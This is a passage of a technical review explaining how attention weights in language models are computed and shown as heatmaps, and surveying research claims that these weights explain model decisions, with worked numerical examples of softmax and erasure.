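# Attention weights as explanations in language research: the claims, their uses and the assumption they share

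## How attention weights are computed and what a heatmap shows

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines information from many parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence, by taking a weighted average. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Most current language models contain attention layers. Because the weights are easy to extract and display over the text, researchers also use them to explain why a model gave a particular output.

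Attention in its present form comes from machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and translated from it, which worked badly for long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced a model that kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. The model learned the weights in the same training as everything else, without labels showing which French word matched which English word. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers and the basis of today's large language models.

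### One attention layer, step by step

The simplest case is a model with a single attention layer that classifies a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes this design in notation that fits most of the early work.

The model first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table. In most of Jain and Wallace's models, an embedding has 300 numbers. An encoder then turns the embeddings into a new sequence of vectors, h₁ to h_T, one for each of the text's T words. The encoder in this period was usually a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and carries a running summary from each word to the next. A bidirectional version runs once in each direction and joins the two results at each position.

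The vector at a position therefore also carries information about other words. In the phrase "dull predictable film", the vector at "film" carries information about "dull". Bahdanau and colleagues designed their encoder so that each vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words nearby. Other encoders combine fewer words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also trained models whose encoder combines a word only with its close neighbours, and models with no encoder, where each vector represents a single word.

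Next the layer compares each vector with a query, a vector q that represents the information to look for at this step. In translation, the query is the network's internal state just before it produces the next word. In question answering, it is a vector that represents the question. A plain classifier has no question, so Serrano and Smith's models use a query that is learned in training and is the same for every text.

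A scoring function turns each comparison into a single number. Two functions dominate. Additive attention, from Bahdanau and colleagues, is a small neural network:

score(hₜ, q) = w · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

Here w, W₁ and W₂ are numbers that the model learns, and tanh squeezes every entry of the vector into the range from −1 to 1. Scaled dot-product attention, from Vaswani and colleagues, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length m:

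score(hₜ, q) = (hₜ · q) / √m

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of two vectors of m numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m. With vectors of 64 numbers, the undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8. The next step would then give nearly all the weight to one position, and training would make little progress. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1. Dot-product attention is also faster in practice because it reduces to matrix multiplication.

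That next step is the softmax function, which converts scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

αₜ = exp(scoreₜ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(score_T))

Suppose the three words of "dull predictable film" receive scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. The exponentials sum to 12.28, and the weights follow.

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
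|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| predictable | 1.3 | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| film | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.10 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. The gap of 0.7 between "dull" and "predictable" doubles the weight, and would still do so if both scores were ten points higher. Softmax also gives every word with a finite score a weight above zero, and one word's weight can grow only if others shrink.

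Finally, the layer multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. In the one-layer classifier, the value vector is hₜ, the same encoder vector used in the scoring. The sum, c = α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T, is a vector that represents the whole text. An output layer multiplies c by further learned numbers and produces the prediction, here a number between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive).

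### From weights to a heatmap

A heatmap shows the weights as shading behind the input words. In the three-word example, the background would be dark behind "dull", half as dark behind "predictable" and faintly tinted behind "film". Jain and Wallace print a heatmap for a film review that contains the complaint "what a waste of time". The model's output is 0.01, meaning the review is almost certainly negative, and the shading makes it look as if "waste" was largely responsible.

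Heatmaps vary in layout and colour. Heatmaps for translation are grids, because each output word has its own set of weights over the source words. In Bahdanau and colleagues' grids, the columns are English words and the rows are French words. White marks a high weight and black marks a weight of zero, the reverse of the later custom. How high a weight is relative to the average also depends on the length of the text. The film reviews in one of Jain and Wallace's collections have 179 words on average, which makes the average weight about 0.006. In such a review, a weight of 0.10, the smallest in the example above, would be eighteen times the average.

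A heatmap shows the proportions in which one attention layer mixed its value vectors. The shading appears on words, but each weight applies to a vector in which the encoder has already combined that word with others. Because weights are never negative, the shading cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

The usual reading goes further. As Serrano and Smith describe it, the reader ranks items by weight and presumes that a higher-weighted item mattered more to the model's output. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) endorse such a reading in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* when they call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Other researchers dispute it, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is Attention Explanation?*

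### Many heads in many layers

Most early claims about attention as explanation concern the design above. Unlike a transformer, it has one attention layer on top of a recurrent network and produces one set of weights for each prediction.

A transformer's attention layer uses three learned transformations to compute a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position in the text. To compute the new vector for position i, the layer scores each position j by comparing i's query with j's key, applies softmax to turn the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the value vectors. This is called self-attention because the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In models that generate text from left to right, the layer sets the scores of all positions after i to minus infinity before applying softmax, so their weights are zero.

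A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned transformations. The original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per attention layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs, transforms them once more and adds the result to its own input, so a position's earlier vector also moves forward without passing through the attention weights. A small network then processes each position separately before the next layer begins. By the upper layers, the vector at a position may contain information from the entire text, and the lower layers in effect serve as the encoder.

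Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. For a passage of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), each head produces a 128-by-128 grid of weights, so the whole model produces about 2.4 million. The one-layer classifier produces 128 for the same passage. To draw a single heatmap from a transformer, one has to choose a layer, a head and the position whose query to display, or average over some of them. One also has to decide how to combine the weights of words that are split into several tokens, as about 8% were in Clark and colleagues' data. They added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them.

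Some layers of recent models have no weights of this kind. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a running state instead of keeping an entry for each past token. This saves memory on long texts, but individual tokens can no longer be retrieved, and there are no per-token weights to show in a heatmap. Hybrid models combine linear attention layers with ordinary ones. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers with linear attention and 6 with full softmax attention, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the share of layers with self-attention as 25% for Kimi Linear, 15% for Nemotron 3 Nano and 8% for Nemotron-H.

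### Influence and the ways to measure it

An attention weight is a quantity inside the model, whereas influence is how much the model's answer depends on a given input. To measure influence, researchers change or remove the input and record how the answer changes, or they use calculus to estimate the effect.

The gradient score uses calculus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, take the score S that a model gives to a class and compute its derivative with respect to each number in a word's embedding e:

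gradient score = |∂S / ∂e|

A large derivative means that a tiny change in the word's vector would change the output a lot. In the example sentence "I hate the movie", the score is high for "hate" and low for the other words. The method gives one derivative for each entry of a word's embedding, so a heatmap of words needs a rule for combining them. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a common rule, which multiplies each derivative by the corresponding entry of the embedding and adds up the products. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed during the calculation, so that their gradient score measures the effect of changing a word slightly while it keeps the weight shown in the heatmap.

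The leave-one-out score is computed without calculus, by deleting one word, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, record the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Jain and Wallace instead add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers and halve the sum. If deleting "dull" changes a model's prediction from 90% negative and 10% positive to 60% negative and 40% positive, their score for "dull" is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

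Erasure intervenes later, at the attention layer. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and observe the output. Erasing "dull" in the running example leaves "predictable" with a weight of 0.75 and "film" with 0.25. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the output might be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Among other outcomes, they look for a decision flip, a change in the model's top-ranked answer.

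Leave-one-out and erasure can give different results for the same word. Leave-one-out deletes "dull" before the encoder runs, so the vectors at "predictable" and "film" also change. Erasure removes only the attention weight on "dull", which takes one vector out of the average and leaves the others unchanged, including any information they carry from "dull". Serrano and Smith chose erasure because it isolates the attention layer from the encoder beneath it.

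Removing one item at a time can miss evidence that is repeated. If a review makes the same complaint in three sentences, deleting any one of them may not change the prediction, even though the three together determine it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore also search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to rationales, which are short extracts of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. Its comprehensiveness measure is the drop in the predicted probability when the rationale is removed, and its sufficiency measure concerns whether the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction.

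These measures have a definite meaning in terms of the model's output, but none of them is a gold standard. A gradient describes the response to a very small change, while a deletion is a large one. Li, Chen and colleagues call first derivatives a rough approximation for highly nonlinear models, and Jain and Wallace decline to treat either of their two measures as ground truth.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

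In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

A badly trained classifier might label every review containing the word "film" as negative. If it classified "dull predictable film", a heatmap that highlighted "film" would be faithful, however odd it looked, while one that highlighted "dull" would be plausible but wrong about how the model classified the review.

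Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of how the confusion would do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a reason that played no part in the prediction. They also describe a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Its heatmap highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps would show how the model reached its answer.

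Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. Comparing a heatmap with the words that human annotators marked as evidence, as DeYoung and colleagues do for rationales, measures plausibility. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these tests should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Whether the model's answer is correct is also irrelevant, since its mistakes have causes too. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision, which can be tested by erasing parts of the input. They do not expect any method to pass every such test, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks, models and even individual inputs.

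## What attention has been used to explain in language research

Since 2014, researchers have published similar-looking attention heatmaps to support very different claims. Some use the weights to match each output word with words of the input. Others use them to explain a single decision, trace translation errors, study whole collections of texts, or describe what one attention head does. Not all of these uses depend on the highest-weighted words having the most influence on the output. The evidence ranges from a few selected heatmaps to accuracy measured on annotated text.

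### Matching output words to input words

An alignment pairs each word of a translation with the source word or words that it translates. Bahdanau and colleagues present their weights as a "soft" alignment, which can link one French word to several English words to different degrees. They print four grids of weights, each for one sentence. They chose the first sentence arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no words outside the model's vocabulary.

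Most of the weight lies along the diagonal, because English and French word order is similar. The exceptions are better evidence that the weights show word alignment. The model translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the weights follow the reversed order, matching "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European". In another sentence, the model translates "the man" as "l'homme". The weights for "l'" cover both "the" and "man", whereas an alignment that had to pair "l'" with "the" alone would leave out the noun, which the form of the French article depends on.

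Bahdanau and colleagues describe these grids in two ways. The first is as alignments, where a weight is the probability that a French word translates a particular English word. Anyone who knows both languages can judge whether the pairing is right. The second is their statement that the grids show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". That is a claim about the model's computation, and a correct alignment does not establish it. The encoder vector at "the" already carries information from "man", so the model might have chosen "l'" with no weight on "man". The part of the network that generates the translation also receives the previous French word, and some words may depend more on the preceding French than on any English word. The model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable network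 without attention. Attention clearly helped the model, but this comparison does not test what a weight on a particular word means.

*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) prints grids of attention weights for English and German next to a reference alignment of the same sentence. The grids for local attention are sharper than those for global attention because local attention gives weight to only a few source words at a time, while global attention covers the whole sentence. The sharper grids are therefore no sign that the local model understood the sentence better. The model read the English sentence backwards, and in the global grid the weights kept returning to the words it had read first, including the full stop, a pattern that is hard to interpret as alignment.

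Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, applied the idea to headlines. Their system, trained on about 4 million news articles, turns an article's opening sentence into a short summary. From a sentence in which the Russian defence minister calls for "a joint front for combating global terrorism", it produces "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". The output matches the input less closely than in translation, since "against" replaces "for combating" and "russia" replaces the minister.

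Rush and colleagues explain attention by starting from a simpler encoder that averages the embeddings of all the input words with equal weights. Attention replaces these with learned weights that change as the model generates the summary. Before the weighting, each position's vector is an average over a small window of neighbouring words, so each weight in their heatmap is more closely tied to its word than it would be with a recurrent encoder. They call the heatmap a soft alignment and use it to illustrate how the system works.

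Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, made a stronger claim about models that write captions for photographs. Their network represents an image as a 14-by-14 grid of vectors and computes a weight for each of the 196 cells before it writes each word. To display the weights, they enlarge the grid sixteenfold, blur it and mark the high weights in white. They write that one advantage of attention is "the ability to visualize what the model 'sees'". They use these maps to examine errors, such as the caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand". A viewer can infer from the white area for "clock" which object the network mistook for one. They say that such maps give an intuition about why the mistakes happened.

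That inference is causal, because it treats the cells under the white area as the source of the wrong word. Several features of the design make it uncertain:

- The network computes its starting state from the plain average of all the cell vectors, so information from the entire image reaches the caption without passing through the attention weights.
- Each cell's vector covers a patch of the image that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' patches.
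- Training in the "soft" version, which averages over cells, includes a penalty that pushes the total weight on each cell, summed over the whole caption, towards 1. A cell may therefore receive weight because it has had little so far.

Xu and colleagues report that the maps correspond "very strongly with human intuition". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence that the maps are plausible, but showing that they are faithful would require changing the image or the weights.

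### Explaining a single decision

Attention weights in translation can be read as an alignment because a translated word usually has a counterpart in the source. A classifier's weights cannot be an alignment in the same sense, since a label such as "negative" has no counterpart in the text, so readers take the words shaded darkest as reasons for the label. Question answering and sentence comparison fall between these two cases.

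#### Answering questions about news stories

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made questions by deleting a name from a news summary and asking a model to supply it. They replaced the names in each story with codes such as "ent23" and reshuffled the codes every time they loaded a story, so that the model had to use the text rather than knowledge of who tends to be in the news. Their Attentive Reader has a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional recurrent network, with the question as the query. They write that attention lets them visualise the model's "inference process".

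One heatmap shows a story about a sailor who died in a parachute accident. The question asks for the name of the "deceased sailor", while the story says that he "was killed" and later refers to him as "he". The model answers correctly, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that it had to connect different words with the same meaning and work out whom the pronoun referred to. They add that it seems to use rougher cues, such as how close a name is to words from the question.

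The heatmap supports a weaker claim, because it shows only which positions received weight. Any connection between "killed" and "deceased" must have arisen in the vectors that the weights were computed from. Hermann and colleagues raise part of this difficulty when they note that each token's vector contains information from distant parts of the story. They also chose the two examples in the main text for being short, while the average story in that validation set had 763 tokens.

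Hermann and colleagues' appendix includes failures, which is unusual in this literature. In two of them, the question is ambiguous and the model picks a place name that would also fit. In another, the question is only "ent77's X denies claim", and the model chooses a wrong name near the word "claims" in the story. Hermann and colleagues tentatively suggest that this word misled the model. Deleting "claims" from the story and running the model again would have tested the suggestion.

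They did run one informative control. The Uniform Reader is the same model with all weights equal, and its accuracy was far lower.

| Method | CNN test accuracy | Daily Mail test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent name that is not in the question | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Uniform Reader | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| Recurrent network without attention | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0% | 69.0% |

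With equal weights, the model did little better than a rule that counts names, so this design needed unequal weights for this task. The result concerns the weights as a whole and does not show that the word shaded darkest in a given story affected the answer most.

#### Comparing two sentences

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, studied the task of classifying whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One recurrent network reads the premise, and a second, starting from the first one's memory, reads the hypothesis. In their word-by-word version, the model computes new attention weights over the premise for each word of the hypothesis, which gives a grid much like those from translation.

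The grids contain striking matches, such as "trashcan" with "garbage can", "kids" with "boy" and "girl", and "outside" with "snow". A clause irrelevant to the answer, "which also has a rope leading out of it", gets almost no weight. Rocktäschel and colleagues say in the abstract that their analysis of the weights demonstrates that the model can reason over pairs of words and phrases. They picked the examples by hand from ten randomly drawn sentence pairs for each model.

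They also give an early and precise warning. The vector from which their model predicts the label is

h* = tanh(Wᵖr + Wˣh_N)

where r is the attention-weighted average of the premise vectors and h_N is the last output of the network that reads the hypothesis. Because that network started from a summary of the premise, h_N can carry everything needed for the decision without any help from r. Interpretations need care, they write, since "the model is not forced to solely rely on representations obtained from attention".

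In Rocktäschel and colleagues' experiments, a model that used only this second route, through h_N, reached 80.9% accuracy. One set of attention weights for the whole hypothesis raised this to 82.3%, and word-by-word attention raised it to 83.5%. When the two sentences are unrelated, most of the weight falls on function words such as articles, and the researchers think h_N then probably dominates. If so, the heatmap would leave out most of what determined the label in those cases.

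Rocktäschel reused the paper's description of the model in a 2017 thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, but changed the phrase for how the model encodes the sentence pair from "fine-grained reasoning" to "fine-grained comparison". "Comparison" better describes what the grids show.

#### Classifying reviews and questions

The claim is most explicit in text classification. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) write that attention provides "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Their model has two attention layers, one that combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and one that combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. Each layer uses one learned query for all texts, which Yang and colleagues compare to the fixed question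 "what is the informative word".

Their heatmaps show sentence weights in red and word weights in blue. The blue shading is each word's weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight, which keeps important words in unimportant sentences visible. A word with a weight of 0.5 in a sentence with a weight of 0.04 appears at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, whereas the plain product would be 0.02. This is sensible for a display, but it makes some words look more prominent than the two weights together would suggest.

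In the heatmap of a positive restaurant review, words like "delicious" and "amazing" are dark, and a remark that the writer does not even like scallops is faint. Yang and colleagues explain that the model takes the context into account and ignores the remark. In a question about why zebras have stripes, which belongs under science and mathematics, the dark words include "camouflage" and "predator". Yang and colleagues point out that the model computes these weights before it selects one of the ten topics. The weights are therefore the same for every topic, so they cannot show why the model selected science rather than, say, health.

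Yang and colleagues plotted the attention weights of every occurrence of "good" and "bad" in a test set of Yelp reviews. In one-star reviews, the weights of "good" cluster near zero, and they rise with the rating. "Bad" shows the opposite trend. The plots establish that the weight the model gives a word can vary with context. Yang and colleagues also say that "good" plays a more important role in reviews with higher ratings, which goes beyond what the plots establish. "Good" can lose weight because a harsh review contains other words with higher scores. And if the model treats "not good" as negative, it may still depend on "good" through the vectors of the neighbouring words, even when the weight of "good" is low.

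A comparison in the same paper suggests that the weights contributed modestly to accuracy. A version of the model that averages words and sentences was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate across six collections of texts. In Hermann and colleagues' question-answering model, equal weights had lowered accuracy by 24 points on one collection and 35 on the other. A classifier trained with equal weights can apparently do most of the necessary selection in its encoder. A review classifier's heatmap is therefore a less complete account of the decision than the Attentive Reader's, although the claim attached to it is stronger.

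#### Opinions about one aspect of a restaurant

In *Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016) used attention for reviews that express several opinions. "The appetizers are ok, but the service is slow" is negative about service but not about food, so their models take an aspect as input along with the sentence. They use heatmaps to analyse "which words decide the sentiment polarity of the sentence given an aspect", and they say that darker words are more important. For the aspect "service", the dark words in one sentence include "fastest delivery times". Another heatmap, for "food", shows a complaint about a tasteless, burned fajita and an overly sweet sauce.

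The equations for the simpler of their two attention models do not fit this account. The score of word t is

scoreₜ = w · tanh([W_h hₜ ; W_v v])

where v is the vector for the aspect and the semicolon means that one vector is stacked on top of the other. Since tanh works on each entry separately, the score splits into two parts:

scoreₜ = w₁ · tanh(W_h hₜ) + w₂ · tanh(W_v v)

The second part is the same for every word, so it cancels out in the softmax, and the weights are identical for "food" and "service". The model uses the aspect nowhere else, so according to the published equations its prediction is also the same for both aspects. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as capturing the key part of a sentence in response to a given aspect. Their fuller model avoids this problem because it also attaches the aspect vector to every word's embedding before encoding.

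The two heatmaps could not have shown whether the aspect had any effect, since they show two different sentences with one aspect each. A sensible pattern of dark words would look equally convincing either way. Showing one sentence twice, with a different aspect each time, would have been a simple check. The accuracies for restaurant reviews were also close, at 82.0% for a recurrent network without attention, 83.1% for the simpler attention model and 84.0% for the fuller one. Both attention models include the direct route through the last encoder vector that Rocktäschel and colleagues had warned about. Wang and colleagues adopted it because it worked better in practice.

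#### Several heatmaps for one sentence

*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) makes a claim about how its model represents a sentence, and only indirectly about a decision. The model computes several sets of weights for the same sentence, and each set produces one row of the matrix that represents the sentence. One kind of heatmap shows a single set, as a hint of what that row encodes. The other adds up all the sets, rescaled to sum to 1, to show which words the representation "takes into account a lot" and which it skips.

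Adding up the sets discards information. If one set gives three words the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the combined heatmap has 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. It no longer shows that the two rows drew on different words, even though later layers may use those rows very differently. The paper says the display adds "an extra layer of interpretation", nearly the same words Xu and colleagues used for their captioning maps.

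Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli took a more sceptical view in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, published in 2018. They paired one premise with several hypotheses that called for different labels and found that the attention maps looked very similar. The maps showed how the model matched the words of the two sentences, but not how the matches affected the label. They therefore computed the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention score, and these gradient maps differed clearly between the examples. Their work also visualises a model's decisions, but it treats the effect of an attention weight as something that still has to be measured.

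### Finding the causes of translation errors

Translation researchers also used attention to investigate mistakes. *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) presents a tool that displays the attention weights together with the alternative translations the system considered. The user can also change the weights and see how the translation changes. For example, if the system skipped a source word that received almost no weight, the user can raise the weight and see whether the system then translates the word. This goes further than inspecting a heatmap because it tests the proposed cause of the error on the same sentence.

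Also in 2017, Ding, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* that attention weights were not enough to explain a translation. The weights connect target words with source words, but they leave out the rest of the network, including the effect of the target words already written. They instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from a value inside the network and works backwards, dividing the credit for it among the values that produced it. They applied it to errors such as omitted and repeated words. A repeated word may well result from the target words before it, which a heatmap over the source sentence cannot show.

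### Learning about a collection of texts

Some researchers use attention mainly to study texts, not the model. They train a classifier to recognise a kind of writing, then examine the attention weights to learn what distinguishes it. Fan Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut did this for satirical news in 2017. They had observed that signs of satire often appear in certain paragraphs and not throughout an article, so they built a model with attention over paragraphs. They then compared paragraph-level and document-level linguistic features to find out which features mattered at each level.

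In *Before Name-calling* (2018), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues studied ad hominem arguments, which attack the opponent instead of the opponent's position. They used debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. They trained a network with self-attention to predict from the preceding discussion whether an ad hominem attack would follow, then examined the words and phrases with high attention weights as possible triggers.

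This use requires more of the weights than explaining a single decision does. The highly weighted words must be the ones the classifier relied on, and they must also reflect a real property of satire or of quarrels. The second condition can fail even when the explanation is perfectly faithful, since a classifier of satirical news might rely on the house style of one website. Looking at many texts together reduces the effect of a few odd heatmaps, but it does not help if the weights are consistently high on the wrong kind of word. A researcher who treats the highly weighted words only as hypotheses can check them in other ways, for instance by counting how often they occur in each kind of text. An unreliable weight then wastes some time but does not lead to a false conclusion.

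### Describing what attention heads do

After the transformer was introduced, researchers became interested in individual attention heads. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that self-attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit, and that many heads appeared to behave in ways related to the structure of the sentence. Their evidence was a small number of pictures in which heads connected distant parts of a phrase or linked the word "its" with the noun it referred to.

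In 2019, Clark and colleagues tested whether attention heads in BERT track grammatical relations, using sentences in which linguists had marked those relations. For each relation, they measured how often a head gave its largest weight to the correct word. One head gave its largest weight to a direct object's verb about 87% of the time, far more often than a rule that always chose the word at a fixed distance was correct. Several heads were each accurate on one relation, but none did well on all of them.

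This is better evidence than most of the work on single decisions offers, partly because the claim is more modest. It concerns only where a head puts its largest weight, which researchers can check by counting. It does not imply that the verb influenced BERT's output through that head. To show that BERT uses the head to process grammar, researchers would have to disable the head and measure what changed.

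### How researchers summarised and cited the claim

In 2019 Jain and Wallace described the view that attention has explanatory value as common in language research. As an example, they quote a 2016 paper on erasure by Li and colleagues, which says that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They leave out the restriction that follows, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", for which Li and colleagues give translation and summarisation as examples. Li and colleagues recommend their own method, erasure, including for tasks that attention does not model well.

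The full sentence endorses how Bahdanau and colleagues and Rush and colleagues used attention. It does not cover sentiment classification, one of the tasks Jain and Wallace later tested, so the quotation supports their description of the field less strongly than it appears to. The description is still fair, because Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues explicitly make the broader claim.

Jain and Wallace cite six works as examples of the claim that attention provides interpretability, and these differ widely:

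- Xu and colleagues place weights on regions of a photograph.
- Choi and colleagues, in 2016, predicted illness from a patient's earlier visits to the doctor with a model called RETAIN.
- Mullenbach and colleagues, in 2018, assigned medical codes to hospital notes with a model called CAML.
- Martins and Astudillo, in 2016, proposed sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can set weights to exactly zero.
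- Xie and colleagues, in 2017, predicted missing facts in a database with weights over learned concepts, which are not input words at all.
- Lei, in work from 2017, trained models to extract a rationale and predict from the extract alone.

In Lei's design, words outside the extract cannot enter the final prediction step, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small softmax weight gives. Evidence about softmax weights in a text classifier therefore may not apply to all six.

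Jain and Wallace say in a footnote that they do not mean to single out any particular work, and that one of them had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability. The attention in that earlier work was supervised, meaning that training included examples of where the weights should go. In another footnote, they say they have the impression that researchers seldom stress interpretability in tasks such as translation, even though attention may be most common there.

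The work on translation errors is an exception to that impression. Lee and colleagues and Ding and colleagues made interpretation their main subject, and Bahdanau and colleagues had already recommended the weights as "an intuitive way to inspect" an alignment. Still, the claims about attention in this work were mostly weaker than those in the classification papers. Bahdanau and colleagues were describing alignment, which can be correct regardless of how much the aligned word influences the output. Lee and colleagues let users test a weight by changing it, and Ding and colleagues turned to another method.

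The table below compares the main claims with the evidence given for them. Claims that highly weighted inputs produced the output count as strong, looser claims about importance, contribution or reasoning count as moderate, and claims that only describe a correspondence or a pattern in the weights count as limited.

| Work | Use of the weights | Strength of claim | Evidence for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
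| Bahdanau and colleagues | Aligning a translation with its source | Limited, with some moderate wording | Four grids, judged by eye |
| Rush and colleagues | Aligning a summary with its source | Limited | An example heatmap |
| Xu and colleagues | Showing what a captioning model "sees" and why it errs | Strong | Example maps, judged by human intuition |
| Hermann and colleagues | Visualising how a model answers a question | Moderate, with a caveat about context | Selected heatmaps, including failures, and a control with equal weights |
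| Rocktäschel and colleagues | Showing how a model compares two sentences | Moderate, with an explicit warning | Hand-picked grids |
| Yang and colleagues | Finding the words and sentences behind a label | Strong | Heatmaps, and the weights of "good" and "bad" by rating |
| Wang and colleagues | Finding the words that "decide" an opinion | Strong | Heatmaps of different sentences |
| *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* | Showing what a sentence vector contains | Moderate | Two kinds of heatmap |
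| Lee and colleagues | Investigating translation errors | Moderate | A tool that lets users change the weights |
| Habernal and colleagues | Finding triggers of personal attacks | Strong | Highly weighted words and phrases |
| Clark and colleagues | Describing individual heads | Limited | Accuracy against grammatical annotations |

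## The assumption that the highest-weighted inputs matter most

The strong claims about attention, such as those about captions, review labels and triggers of personal attacks, share the assumption that inputs with high attention weights "are responsible for model outputs", as Jain and Wallace put it. They wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated this assumption.

Serrano and Smith state the assumption as a ranking, in which items with higher weights are "more important" to the model's output. Their items are the vectors that enter the attention layer, after the encoder has mixed information from different words, whereas Jain and Wallace mean the input words themselves. Serrano and Smith call their version the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

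Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, gives a third wording: "the bigger the weight, the more critical the input element is". Chaszczewicz calls this idea of importance abstract and ill-defined. One problem is that such wordings cover claims of quite different strength.

### Three readings of a heatmap

A reader can draw three conclusions from the weights:

- **Top input:** the input with the highest weight has the most influence on the output.
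- **Ranking:** the order of all the inputs by weight is their order by influence.
- **Size:** influence is proportional to weight, so a word with twice the weight has twice the influence.

If the size reading is true, the ranking reading is true as well, and if the ranking reading is true, so is the top-input reading. The reverse does not hold, as the phrase "dull predictable film" can show. Suppose that the output layer multiplies the summed vector c by learned numbers w to get a score, and that a score below zero means a negative review. Each word's vector then has a score of its own, sₜ = w · hₜ, and the model's score is the weighted average of these:

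score = α₁s₁ + … + α_T s_T

Erasing word t and rescaling the other weights leaves the weighted average of the other words' scores. Call that average s₋ₜ. The change in the model's score is then

change = αₜ (s₋ₜ − sₜ)

Erasing a word therefore changes the model's score by the word's weight multiplied by the difference between the other words' average score and its own. With the weights used earlier and invented scores of −3 for "dull", −2 for "predictable" and 0 for "film", the model's score is −2.40.

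| Word | Attention weight | Own score | Model's score after erasure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.60 | −3 | −1.50 | +0.90 |
| predictable | 0.30 | −2 | −2.57 | −0.17 |
| film | 0.10 | 0 | −2.67 | −0.27 |

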